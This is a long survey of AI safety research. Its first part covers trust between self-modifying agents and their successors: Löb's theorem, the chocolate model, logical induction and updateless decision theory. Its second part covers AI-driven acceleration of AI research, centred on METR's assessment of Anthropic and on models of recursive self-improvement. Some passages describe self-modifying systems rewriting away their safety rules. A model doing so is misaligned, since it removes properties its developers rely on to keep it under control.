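An agent in this construction acts only if it can prove that nothing bad will happen in the next κ steps. Suppose its action is to build a successor that follows the same rule and takes over one step later. The successor will act only if it can prove that the κ steps after it takes over are safe. The parent can trust that proof for κ − 1 steps. Adding the one step it has checked itself gives the κ steps it needs to approve the successor.

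The weakened principle does not make the system prove false statements. When κ is 0, the principle adds no assumption, so every theorem is true. When κ is 1, it adds only the assumption that the theorems for κ = 0 are true, which they are. The same argument works for 2, 3 and every larger number. An outsider can conclude that the whole line of agents stays safe for any number of steps.

The method works only if the goal is about safety for κ steps, so an agent that just wants something to happen eventually can't use it. Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar implemented a related technique in the proof checker HOL4 in 2015, but it relied on an infinite series of axioms stronger than those of ZFC.

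### The chocolate model

Löb's theorem can also help agents trust each other. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI safety*, explains this with the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each of two players does better by defecting, although both would be better off if both cooperated. Suppose the players are programs that can read each other's code, and both are copies of FairBot, which cooperates only if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate. Peano arithmetic proves that if it is provable that both cooperate, then both cooperate, because each FairBot will find the proof it needs. By Löb's theorem, Peano arithmetic therefore proves that both cooperate.

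A forum post, *Loebian cooperation in the tiling agents problem*, applies this idea to successors. A program X is asked either whether it would like some chocolate or whether it accepts a program Y, whose code it is given, as its successor. X wins if it says yes to chocolate and so does every successor it accepts, every successor that those accept, and so on. X can find out whether any given statement has a proof in Peano arithmetic, which no real program can always do.

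It is easy to write a winner that accepts no successors, or only exact copies of itself, but neither could improve. A more useful rule is to accept a successor Y if there is a proof that Y is a winner, but the Löbian obstacle prevents a program with this rule from accepting itself.

X could instead accept Y if there is a proof of the statement "if X is a winner, then Y is a winner". X then accepts itself, but it also accepts every other program. Suppose the statement has a proof, so that X accepts Y. Winners accept only winners, so if X is a winner, Y is too, which is what the statement says. This reasoning can be formalized in arithmetic, so by Löb's theorem the statement is provable for every Y, including programs that refuse chocolate.

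The post's solution is to count the steps a program takes to lose. A program loses in one step if it refuses chocolate, in two if it accepts a program that refuses chocolate, and so on. X accepts chocolate, and it accepts Y if there is a proof that Y can't lose in fewer steps than X. Since X can't lose in one step, neither can any successor it accepts, provided that arithmetic proves only true statements. X therefore can't lose in two steps, so neither can its successors, and the same reasoning extends to any number of steps. The argument that made X accept everything now fails, because X accepting Y shows only that Y can't lose more than one step sooner than X, while X requires a proof that Y can't lose any sooner.

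The program X accepts itself. By Löb's theorem, it can also accept a rewritten version, X′, that uses the same rule but compares candidates with X′ instead of X. Let E be the statement that X and X′ last equally long. If E has a proof, then any proof that some Y lasts as long as X can be turned into a proof that Y lasts as long as X′, and vice versa. The two programs therefore accept the same successors, which makes E true. Since this argument can be formalized in arithmetic, Löb's theorem implies that E has a proof.

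In 2025 *Working through a small tiling result* offered another solution. It calls a program good if it takes the chocolate and, for every successor it accepts, there is a proof that the successor is good in the same sense. The program accepts exactly the successors it can prove good. The program can approve itself easily, because its own rule ensures that every successor it accepts will come with such a proof. The parent proves only that each descendant will come with a proof, not that each will take the chocolate. Concluding that they all will requires the further assumption that those proofs are sound.

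The method is brittle because it rejects a successor that acts on a proof that a safety proof exists, rather than on the safety proof itself. The post describes the change as specific to this problem and argues that a better theory would produce it without anyone having to design it by hand.

Real programs can search only proofs of limited length. Andrew Critch proved that two FairBots with such a limit still cooperate if the limit is high enough, but Levine lists finding the minimum limit as an open problem. The chocolate model also reduces safety to one answer that anyone can check, and it has no measure of whether a successor is more capable.

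### Probabilities instead of proofs

In 2013 Christiano, Yudkowsky, Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász considered a system that assigns probabilities to statements, including statements about its own probabilities. They required that, for every statement φ and all fractions a and b,

if a < P(φ) < b, then P(a < P(φ) < b) = 1.

In other words, the system is certain of every range that its probabilities strictly fall within. They proved that assignments with this property exist.

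The sentence G, defined as "the probability of G is below 1/2", shows why the rule uses ranges. If P(G) were below 1/2, the system would be certain of that, and therefore certain of G, so P(G) would be 1. If P(G) were above 1/2, the system would be certain that G is false, so P(G) would be 0. Both cases are contradictory, so P(G) is exactly 1/2. The system is certain that P(G) lies within any range around 1/2, however narrow, but it gives only a 50% chance to P(G) being below 1/2.

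Uncertainty this small would hardly matter to a parent system. A bigger problem is that no program can compute these probabilities, because they would have to separate every provable statement from every refutable one. Fallenstein also found in 2014 that an agent using such probabilities can still procrastinate forever.

Researchers later developed reflective oracles, which let an agent form beliefs about agents like itself. According to *Seeking Collaborators*, both these oracles and Christiano's probabilities assume a kind of computation that can look ahead to the output of any computation, including itself. A parent with this power could see what its successor will do, so it would not need to trust reasoning it can't follow.

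Logical induction, which Scott Garrabrant and colleagues introduced in 2016, is computable. It treats each mathematical statement as a share that pays a dollar if the statement is true, and the share's price on a given day is the statement's probability. A slow process keeps proving theorems. The prices must prevent any trader using a polynomial-time strategy from making unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount. Suppose a long series of statements each had a price of 30 cents, but only 10% of them turned out to be true. A trader could keep selling the shares at a profit, so the prices must eventually fall to about 10 cents.

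The same reasoning leads to a self-trust theorem. Roughly, if today's system learns only that its price for a statement will be above 70 cents on some later day, today's price should be at least about 70 cents. The system doesn't need to know how its later self will reach that price. This is close to what Vingean reflection requires, since a parent system could defer to better reasoning without carrying it out first.

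The theorem applies only in the limit, so it doesn't establish when the trust becomes reliable. Gödel's theorem also still limits the system's certainty. The system becomes almost certain that arithmetic has no proof of a contradiction within any given number of symbols, but the probability it assigns to arithmetic having no contradiction at all converges to a value strictly between 0 and 1.

The algorithm is also far too slow to use. It checks possible trades against the ways unproved statements could turn out true or false, and 100 independent statements allow about 10³⁰ combinations. Researchers would have to find a much faster method that keeps the self-trust property for the decisions a parent faces.

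### Systems that prove their own consistency

Gödel's theorem applies only to systems with enough arithmetic. Dan Willard constructed weaker systems that prove their own consistency but can't prove that every two numbers have a product. The proof of Gödel's theorem needs numbers that encode long proofs, and these numbers grow too quickly for Willard's systems to prove that they exist. His systems can still prove versions of many theorems of ordinary arithmetic.

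A parent that uses one of Willard's systems can prove that a successor using the same system is consistent. But Willard included the statement of consistency as an axiom, so the parent's proof only repeats what its designer assumed. The evidence for the axiom is Willard's own argument, which uses mathematics stronger than the system's own. The parent would also find it hard to reason about a successor's code, because it could not assume that any two numbers have a product.

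Sergei Artemov argues that Gödel's theorem concerns a stronger statement than mathematicians mean by consistency. Mathematicians mean that no actual proof, which is a finite text, ends in 0 = 1. The usual formula states that no number encodes a proof of 0 = 1, which also covers strange "numbers" beyond the ordinary ones that Peano arithmetic can't rule out. Artemov gives a procedure that takes any finite proof in Peano arithmetic and produces another proof, also in Peano arithmetic, that the first does not end in 0 = 1. Peano arithmetic can prove that this procedure always works.

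A much cruder procedure also fits this description. If the last line of the given proof is not 0 = 1, the procedure writes out that check as a proof. If it is 0 = 1, the procedure uses the contradiction, from which anything follows, to prove that the last line is something else. This would work even for an inconsistent system, so a guarantee of this form is weak evidence that a successor's system is sound. Artemov's procedure is more informative because it verifies that each line is true, but it still starts from a finished proof. The parent can check a proof the successor has already written that an action is safe, but it needs a reason to trust proofs that nobody has written yet.

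*Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) proposes two logics of knowledge and belief that avoid Löb's theorem. The theorem follows if an agent can form self-referential sentences and three rules apply: it knows whatever follows from things it knows, it knows that it knows them, and it knows every theorem of its logic. Many standard models of rational agents include these rules. A logic that avoids the theorem but keeps self-reference must restrict at least one of them, so its agents will sometimes fail to draw a conclusion or to recognise their own knowledge.

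### Tiling results from 2025 and 2026

*Understanding Trust*, by Demski and colleagues, drops the requirement of a safety proof for every action. It studies when agents that maximise expected utility would want to change how they make decisions. Its results concern versions of updateless decision theory, in which an agent uses its initial beliefs to choose the best rule for acting and then follows that rule whatever it learns.

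In one thought experiment, a reliable predictor tosses a fair coin. On tails, it asks an agent for $100. On heads, it gives the agent $10,000, but only if it predicts that the agent would have paid on tails. Before the toss, an agent that pays can expect to gain $4,950 on average. An agent that recalculates after seeing tails has nothing to gain by paying, so before the toss it would want to rewrite itself into one that pays. An updateless agent would pay on tails without having to rewrite itself.

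The main theorem is that an updateless agent never strictly prefers modifying itself to the best action that does not modify it. The proof assumes that an agent's rewriting itself to do B later is worth exactly as much as taking some ordinary action now and then doing B. An agent that does not rewrite itself can take the same ordinary action and will choose its later action by the same standard, so it expects to do at least as well. The assumption fails if someone rewards or punishes agents for rewriting themselves.

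The theorem also requires logical omniscience, meaning the agent already knows every logical consequence of its beliefs. Vingean reflection is difficult because a parent lacks this knowledge. The theorem also treats self-modification as a special kind of action whose effects are certain. According to *Understanding Trust project update*, the follow-up *Communication & Trust* relaxes this assumption by giving every action some chance of disrupting the agent's computation.

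*Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, from 2026, replaces the assumption of omniscience with learning. It first shows that if an agent undervalues leaving a choice to its later self by at most ε, and everything else is exact, its preference for rewriting itself is at most ε. It then proves that if an agent improves its estimates over many rounds, its average preference for rewriting itself tends to zero.

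One version of the proof also assumes that the agent's choice in one situation is not evidence about its choice in another. Without this assumption, the agent can pick the worse action. In the paper's example, action A is worth 0.9 or 0.2, depending on what the agent does elsewhere, and action B is worth 0.8 or 0.1, so A is better in both cases. But if the agent believes that choosing A goes with the bad case and choosing B with the good one, it expects 0.2 from A and 0.8 from B, so it picks B.

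The agent can avoid this assumption by trying every combination of ordinary actions infinitely often, but less and less frequently. It can learn the value of an irreversible rewrite without carrying it out, because some combination of ordinary actions has the same value. An agent that acts only once can't learn this way.

An average that tends to zero still allows infinitely many exceptions. If the agent strongly preferred a rewrite in rounds 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, it would do so in only 20 of the first million rounds, but a single bad rewrite might do lasting harm. The proof also assumes that the modified agent keeps using the same probabilities. A separate successor would usually form its own, and the paper leaves that case open. Demski now works on the similar question of when one learning process with limited computing power should come to trust another.

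Zhang and colleagues avoid the need for general trust by judging a successor only on what it does in a simulation of at most T steps. A program can always carry out this check, and the parent does not have to prove its own reasoning sound. But the check gives no assurance about anything after step T, and the parent has to run the successor's reasoning instead of trusting it. If T stays at a billion steps and each successor runs ten times as fast as its parent, a check that covers one second of the first system's operation covers a millisecond of the fourth's.

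### Keeping the method of reasoning fixed

Developers could avoid much of the problem by never letting a system replace its basic method of reasoning or learning. The system could still gain knowledge, skills and computing power, and people would need to justify the method only once. On this view, the Löbian obstacle matters for a system that rewrites itself completely on its way to superintelligence, but a very capable system might not need to do that.

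The system must then be unable to change the fixed part. Zhang and colleagues prove that the self-modifying programs in their model can, through a series of rewrites, turn their text into any other, including one without the original safety rules. They conclude that something outside the part the program can rewrite has to enforce those rules.

A further objection is that fixing the learning algorithm does not fix how the trained system reasons. Developers can hold a language model's training procedure constant, but they don't know in detail how the resulting model reasons. Parts of such a system might plan and have their own aims for self-improvement, and a guarantee about what training eventually converges to may apply too late to help. A system that has no good reason to trust its future decisions may also have a motive to change itself, perhaps in ways that remove the properties its developers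 relied on. The fixed-method approach is therefore most convincing when people fully understand the method, as with a proof checker, and much less convincing for a large neural network.

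## Whether AI assistance speeds up AI development and compounds

AI laboratories already use their models to help build the next ones, and they test whether the new models can be trusted rather than proving it. If AI assistance makes better models arrive sooner, and those models help even more, development could keep accelerating. AI R&D acceleration is how much faster AI capabilities improve than they would without AI assistance. Researchers can't observe the same laboratory both with and without AI, so they compare its current pace with an earlier one and estimate how much of the change AI caused.

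### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The most detailed estimate comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff working at Anthropic for eleven weeks. It held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use.

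METR's main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results into one score. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval: 1.5 to 2.8).

The interval leaves out much of the uncertainty. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, explains that the interval covers errors in each model's score but not the choice of which models to include. The scale of the index also depends on an assumption about the tasks' relative difficulty. If the index exaggerates the difficulty of the hardest tasks, recent progress looks faster than it was. METR's other analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and most fit the data about equally well.

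When METR included models from all developers, the estimated acceleration fell from 1.9 to 1.4. Anthropic's earlier results may have understated its progress, making the later rise look too steep. If so, the true acceleration is smaller than 1.9. Alternatively, other developers may tune their models more closely to benchmarks than Anthropic does.

Scores for unreleased models make a lasting change in the rate of progress more plausible. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that the public models' scores alone could fit a single jump when Claude Mythos Preview appeared, followed by progress at the old rate. Scores for the newer, unreleased models don't fit that pattern.

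Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but they would not have been surprised if it were 1.3 or 3 times as fast. The conclusion applies to well-specified tasks, which a program or another model can grade. The shadow evaluations showed that agents can do badly when no such grading exists, so the pace of progress on open-ended work may be quite different.

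METR reports that Anthropic "redacted a majority of the evidence we found most informative" to avoid helping other developers speed up, so readers can't check that evidence. Bot Mutiny lists estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks and forecasts among the redactions. METR could disclose that a redaction mattered, but not what had been removed. METR received free use of Anthropic's models but no other payment from the company. One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work.

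Whether the factor exceeds 2 matters because Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold there. In August, the company said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa reports that the private version of the same document called a factor above 2 plausible, and that METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in it. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risks from the models Anthropic had in mid-July were low, but finds it plausible that these models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. The uncertainty in any of these estimates is much larger than the difference between 1.97 and 2, so it won't be clear that such a threshold has been crossed until the pace is well past it.

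### How much of the acceleration AI caused

METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. If that means 80% of the increase from the old pace to double that pace, Anthropic would now be progressing about 1.2 times as fast as before without the extra help from AI. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that other factors probably played a larger role in late 2025.

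METR confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause, but other explanations remain. One researcher told METR that hiring was probably the biggest factor. Training methods have also changed. Epoch AI found that three of four measures of AI progress had sped up since 2023, seemingly because of reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. Their scores jumped once and then rose two to three times as fast as those of other models. Reasoning models can explain only part of the change at Anthropic, because the company released its first one in February 2025, several months before METR's earlier period ended.

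Separating these causes requires a model of how research works. One such model multiplies two inputs, the labour of people and AI systems and the compute available for experiments:

pace = constant × labour⁰·⁵⁵ × compute⁰·⁴⁵.

With four times the labour and the same compute, research goes 4⁰·⁵⁵ = 2.1 times as fast. The gain is less than fourfold because the researchers share the same chips. Doubling the compute as well multiplies the pace by another 2⁰·⁴⁵ = 1.4, to 2.9 times the original.

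In *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, Tadepalli (2026) uses this model, from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, to argue that METR attributes too much of the acceleration to AI. If AI makes researchers four times as productive, they have four times as many ideas to test, so the company has a strong reason to give them four times the compute. Research then goes four times as fast. Labour contributes a factor of 2.1 to this speedup and compute a factor of 1.9, a split of 55% to 45%. Applying this split to METR's 80% attributes 44% of the acceleration to AI and 36% to research compute. METR's finding about training compute does not rule this out, because a company can run more experiments without making its final training runs grow faster.

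Some of METR's interviews support Tadepalli. Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), an AI-written summary of the argument, quotes a researcher as being "now only bottlenecked on ideas & compute". The argument also assumes that extra compute always costs about the same, but Anthropic has to buy more chips or take them from training and customers. According to Barlark, AI's share would return to 80% if the cost of additional compute rose about 2.5-fold with every doubling. Research compute was also presumably growing before October 2025, so only growth beyond the earlier rate can explain an acceleration. Tadepalli infers that growth from Anthropic's incentives, not its records.

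The two estimates may also measure different things. If Anthropic bought the extra compute because AI had made experiments more valuable, then without AI it would have had neither the labour nor the compute, so AI caused both contributions. But as Tadepalli concludes, a government that limited research compute would still prevent the compute's share of the acceleration, whatever the reason for buying it. This conclusion does not depend on whether METR's 80% is right.

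### How much faster the researchers work

Ajeya Cotra argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that if AI has doubled the overall pace, it must have sped up the researchers far more. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the redacted evidence.

A model's capability depends on both training compute and how efficiently the company's methods use it. If each accounted for half of past progress and compute keeps growing at its old rate, efficiency has to improve three times as fast to double the overall rate of progress. If efficiency accounted for two thirds, it has to improve 2.5 times as fast. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty about how much of this comes from AI. If labour and compute matter equally in research and research compute gets no extra boost, labour has to rise by the square of the speed-up, or 4 to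 9 times. Cotra raises this to about 10 because faster progress uses up the easier ideas sooner. A figure of 10 means AI helps as much as if everyone at Anthropic could think, read and type ten times as fast.

The squaring step depends on how much research compute Anthropic added. If compute grew in proportion to labour, as Tadepalli argues, labour would have to grow only two- to threefold, before the correction for ideas getting harder to find. The same doubling of progress could therefore reflect very different effects on researchers.

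In informal polls in October, Anthropic's staff estimated that the company's best internal model made them about 12 times as fast on average. This is close to Cotra's figure, but the staff voted with emoji reactions on Slack, and METR treated the result as very loose evidence. People are poor judges of how much AI speeds them up. In a trial METR ran in 2025, experienced programmers believed that AI had made them about 20% faster, but it had made them about 20% slower. METR (2026) had criticised Anthropic in May for relying on a staff survey with a small sample and coarse answer options, and for counting one missing answer as a "no".

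Anthropic staff had earlier reported a fourfold productivity gain from Claude Mythos Preview. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* defines this as a gain so large that Anthropic would do equally well without AI assistance if its technical employees worked four hours for every hour that passed. Greenblatt thought a gain that large very unlikely. Mowshowitz reports that Greenblatt had expected an overall speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, so METR's result was well above what at least one informed sceptic had predicted.

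### Code written and software released

Counts of code avoid the problem of self-reports, but they measure volume rather than productivity. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's engineers added about eight times as much code per person per day as in 2021–2024. Anthropic calls this "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain". Tom's Hardware also reports that Claude's success rate on the company's hardest and least specified coding tasks rose 50 percentage points in six months, to 76% in May.

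According to METR's research *Notes*, Thomas Kwa argued in July that an eightfold increase in code implies that coding agents alone had made Anthropic's researchers more than twice as productive. If code and all other work matter equally and only code has increased, research output rises by a factor of the square root of 8, or about 2.8. If AI uses twice as many lines as a person to do the same thing, the real increase in code is fourfold and output only doubles. If half of the remaining code is also barely worth having, output rises by a factor of about 1.4.

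Some AI-written code may have little value. METR found that software maintainers would reject about half of the AI-written changes that pass the tests in SWE-bench Verified. A 2026 study by Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, and that downloads did not rise to match. A release also requires review, testing and decisions about what to build, and AI may speed these up much less than it speeds up writing code.

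*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) found less sign of waste. It followed 802 developers at a firm that had ordered its staff to double their output with AI. The number of proposed code changes per developer doubled, and the share that the firm later reversed did not rise. But a change that works can still add little, and developers with a quota have a reason to split their work into smaller changes.

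Demirer and colleagues found a relation between coding activity and software releases. If it also held at Anthropic, eight times the code would mean about 1.7 times the output. The comparison is rough because a software release is not a research result, but it shows that METR's estimate of a doubled pace is compatible with the far larger growth in code.

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* introduces measures of the work AI does, how well people oversee AI agents and how the company divides its compute. In its figures for September, Anthropic says Claude "leads" 26 percent of its AI R&D work (Campbell, 2026). Benjamin Todd, whom Mowshowitz quotes, extrapolates from the trend that Claude will lead internal research by mid-2027 and perhaps automate nearly all of it by the end of that year. This trend could flatten before it reaches 100%,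 because the last tasks to automate, such as deciding which question is worth months of work, may be much harder than the first.

### When the feedback sustains itself

A single increase in labour raises the pace of research only once. The pace can keep rising without outside help only if each improvement adds research labour fast enough to outweigh the growing difficulty of finding the next one.

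If research compute stays fixed and AI systems do all the research, each doubling of software efficiency lets twice as many AI researchers run on the same chips, which multiplies the pace of research by 2⁰·⁵⁵, or 1.46. If each doubling also requires 1.3 times as much research as the last, it takes 1.3/1.46, or 89%, as long. If the first doubling takes 12 months, the tenth takes about four.

If each doubling instead requires 1.6 times as much research as the last, it takes 9% longer than the last, and the tenth takes about 27 months. AI does all the research in both cases, but development accelerates only in the first. Complete automation is therefore not enough for an intelligence explosion, and it isn't strictly necessary either, because AI that does only part of the research can still add labour faster than ideas get harder to find. In its May review, METR criticised Anthropic for overlooking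 the possibility of substantial acceleration before full automation.

Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham of METR presented a more general model in July 2026. The full paper, *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026), states the condition in terms of elasticities. An elasticity is the percentage by which one quantity changes when another rises by 1%. In the example, 1% more efficient software gives 1% more labour, which gives 0.55% more research. The same 1% gain in efficiency raises the difficulty of further progress by 0.38% in the case with a factor of 1.3 and by 0.68% in the case with a factor of 1.6. Assessing a longer loop means multiplying the elasticities of all its links, so a single low elasticity can stop the acceleration.

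Cunningham and colleagues find, by a rough calculation, that the feedback is not yet strong enough to sustain itself but seems to be getting stronger. Their paper appeared in September, before METR's assessment of Anthropic. A doubled pace is consistent with their finding, because AI can speed up research while the feedback is still too weak to sustain itself.

*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) expresses the same condition as a reproduction number, like the one epidemiologists use for the spread of a disease. This number compares the strength of the feedback with the rate at which progress gets harder, and improvements compound when it is above 1. In the simple example, the ratio of the two is about 1.4 in the first case and 0.8 in the second. The paper notes that progress can be rapid while the number is below 1, and that the number can pass 1 before anyone sees an acceleration.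 In the first case, the second doubling takes only about six weeks less than the first, a difference too small to detect with an index that has an interval from 1.5 to 2.8.

Revenue creates another feedback loop, because better models bring in more money, which pays for more compute. Todd estimates in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8-fold in early 2026. If research compute also doubled with each doubling of efficiency, research would go twice as fast instead of 1.46 times as fast. Development would then accelerate even if each doubling required 1.6 times as much research as the last. This loop depends on customers and chip factories, so it could slow down for reasons unrelated to AI's skill at research.

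### What remains poorly known

The multiplicative formula lets labour make up for any shortage of compute, which may be wrong. If every idea needs a full-scale test, extra researchers eventually have to wait for chips. A formula in which labour and compute substitute for each other less easily is

pace = 1/(0.55/labour + 0.45/compute),

where both inputs are multiples of their starting values. The table compares the two.

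| Labour | Research compute | Pace by the first formula | Pace by the second formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 times | Unchanged | 2.1 | 1.7 |
| 4 times | 2 times | 2.9 | 2.8 |
| 10 times | Unchanged | 3.5 | 2.0 |
| 10 times | 2 times | 4.8 | 3.6 |
| Unlimited | Unchanged | Unlimited | 2.2 |

The second formula implies that a company whose researchers were ten times as productive would already have had most of the speed-up it could ever get from labour alone, while the first implies that much more would still be possible. The two formulas are hard to distinguish using data from a period when the pace rose from 1 to 2.

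*Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that METR found no bottleneck in computing power or data holding back Anthropic's progress. Lorica adds that METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. This is evidence against a limit in the near term, although Anthropic redacted the details. It is weaker evidence about later years, because a company that keeps adding compute may not reach the limit until it runs out of money or chips.

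Estimates of how fast ideas get harder to find are also uncertain. Researchers can measure how much less compute a new method needs to match an older method's score, but the estimates also depend on how much labour and compute went into finding that method. The laboratories have that information and mostly keep it private.

How much a better model adds to research labour may be the hardest link to measure. On TasteVal, the compute that the best models save has doubled about every three months, which suggests a strong link for work that can be clearly scored. But AlphaEvolve cut Gemini's training time by 1%, which suggests a weak link. In Weco's ignition test, an improved research agent did no better at improving agents than the one people had designed, although the test was too small to rule out a useful difference.

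Cotra claims that if the acceleration compounds, a "naive extrapolation" leads to superintelligence within a year. That claim depends on all these quantities. The METR report supports the claim that AI now does a lot of useful research at Anthropic. It provides much less evidence of compounding, which would require the pace to keep rising rather than stay at twice its old level. As ideas get harder to find, even holding that pace may take steadily more help from AI, but the same would be true if progress were about to level off.

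The current pace also depends on people. Chan and Huamani quote METR's conclusion that AI can't yet make "highly significant and fully autonomous contributions" to the most important parts of model training. But Anthropic's researchers saw signs that such contributions could come soon. METR judged the risk from Anthropic's models to be low mainly because their capabilities are limited, and that reason will no longer hold if such contributions come.

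### The proportionality thesis

Philosophers discussed this feedback before anyone could measure it. In *The Singularity* (2010), David Chalmers reconstructed Good's argument and identified a premise it needs, the proportionality thesis, which holds that increases in intelligence always bring proportionate increases in the ability to design intelligent systems. If each system can design a successor 10% more intelligent than itself, the fiftieth is more than 100 times as intelligent as the first. If the gain instead halves each time, from 10% to 5% to 2.5%, no system is ever more than about 21% more intelligent than the first.

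Intelligence has no agreed unit, so it is unclear what "10% more" means. Chalmers replies that the argument can use any measurable ability instead, as long as systems with more of it are better at creating systems with still more, and it is linked to other abilities we care about. Skill at AI research is an obvious candidate. METR's index measures performance on benchmarks, and twice the score need not mean twice the ability to design a model.

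David Thorstad argues in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024) that such growth is unlikely to last. Research gets harder as a field uses up its easier ideas. Keeping the number of transistors on a chip growing at its historical rate took about 18 times as many researchers in the 2010s as in the early 1970s. A process can also go only as fast as its slowest essential part. More hardware has often produced disappointing gains; computers needed exponentially more power to keep improving steadily at chess. Thorstad concludes that supporters of the intelligence explosion hypothesis have to show that gains in AI will escape these patterns, and that they have not done so.

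The transistor example is weaker evidence than it seems. There were about 21 doublings in that period, so each one raised the number of researchers needed by about 15%. If each doubling had also doubled the supply of researchers, progress would have accelerated enormously. That did not happen because faster chips do not add researchers, whereas AI could supply research labour. The example shows that ideas get harder to find, but it leaves open whether AI would add labour fast enough to offset this. The objections about bottlenecks and poor returns on hardware matter more.

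The measurements from Anthropic partly support each side. If Cotra is right that doubling the pace took about ten times the labour, then adding labour alone speeds up progress far less than proportionately, as Thorstad would expect. But AI is already capable enough to replace much research labour, and METR found no bottleneck about to stop the acceleration. Chalmers's thesis concerns many generations, while a single year covers only a few.

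### What AI researchers expect

AI researchers also disagree about how far the feedback will go. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Severin Field, Raymond Douglas and David Krueger interviewed 25 researchers from universities and leading laboratories. Twenty named automating AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Most expected AI to develop from an assistant into an autonomous developer, but the academics were more sceptical than the laboratory researchers that explosive growth would follow.

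Laboratory staff know more about what unreleased models can do, but they also have more reason to believe their work is important. Field and colleagues interviewed the 25 participants in August and September 2025, just before the period in which METR found that Anthropic's progress had sped up. Seventeen expected companies or governments to keep the most capable research systems increasingly to themselves, and almost all 25 favoured measures to make AI development more transparent.
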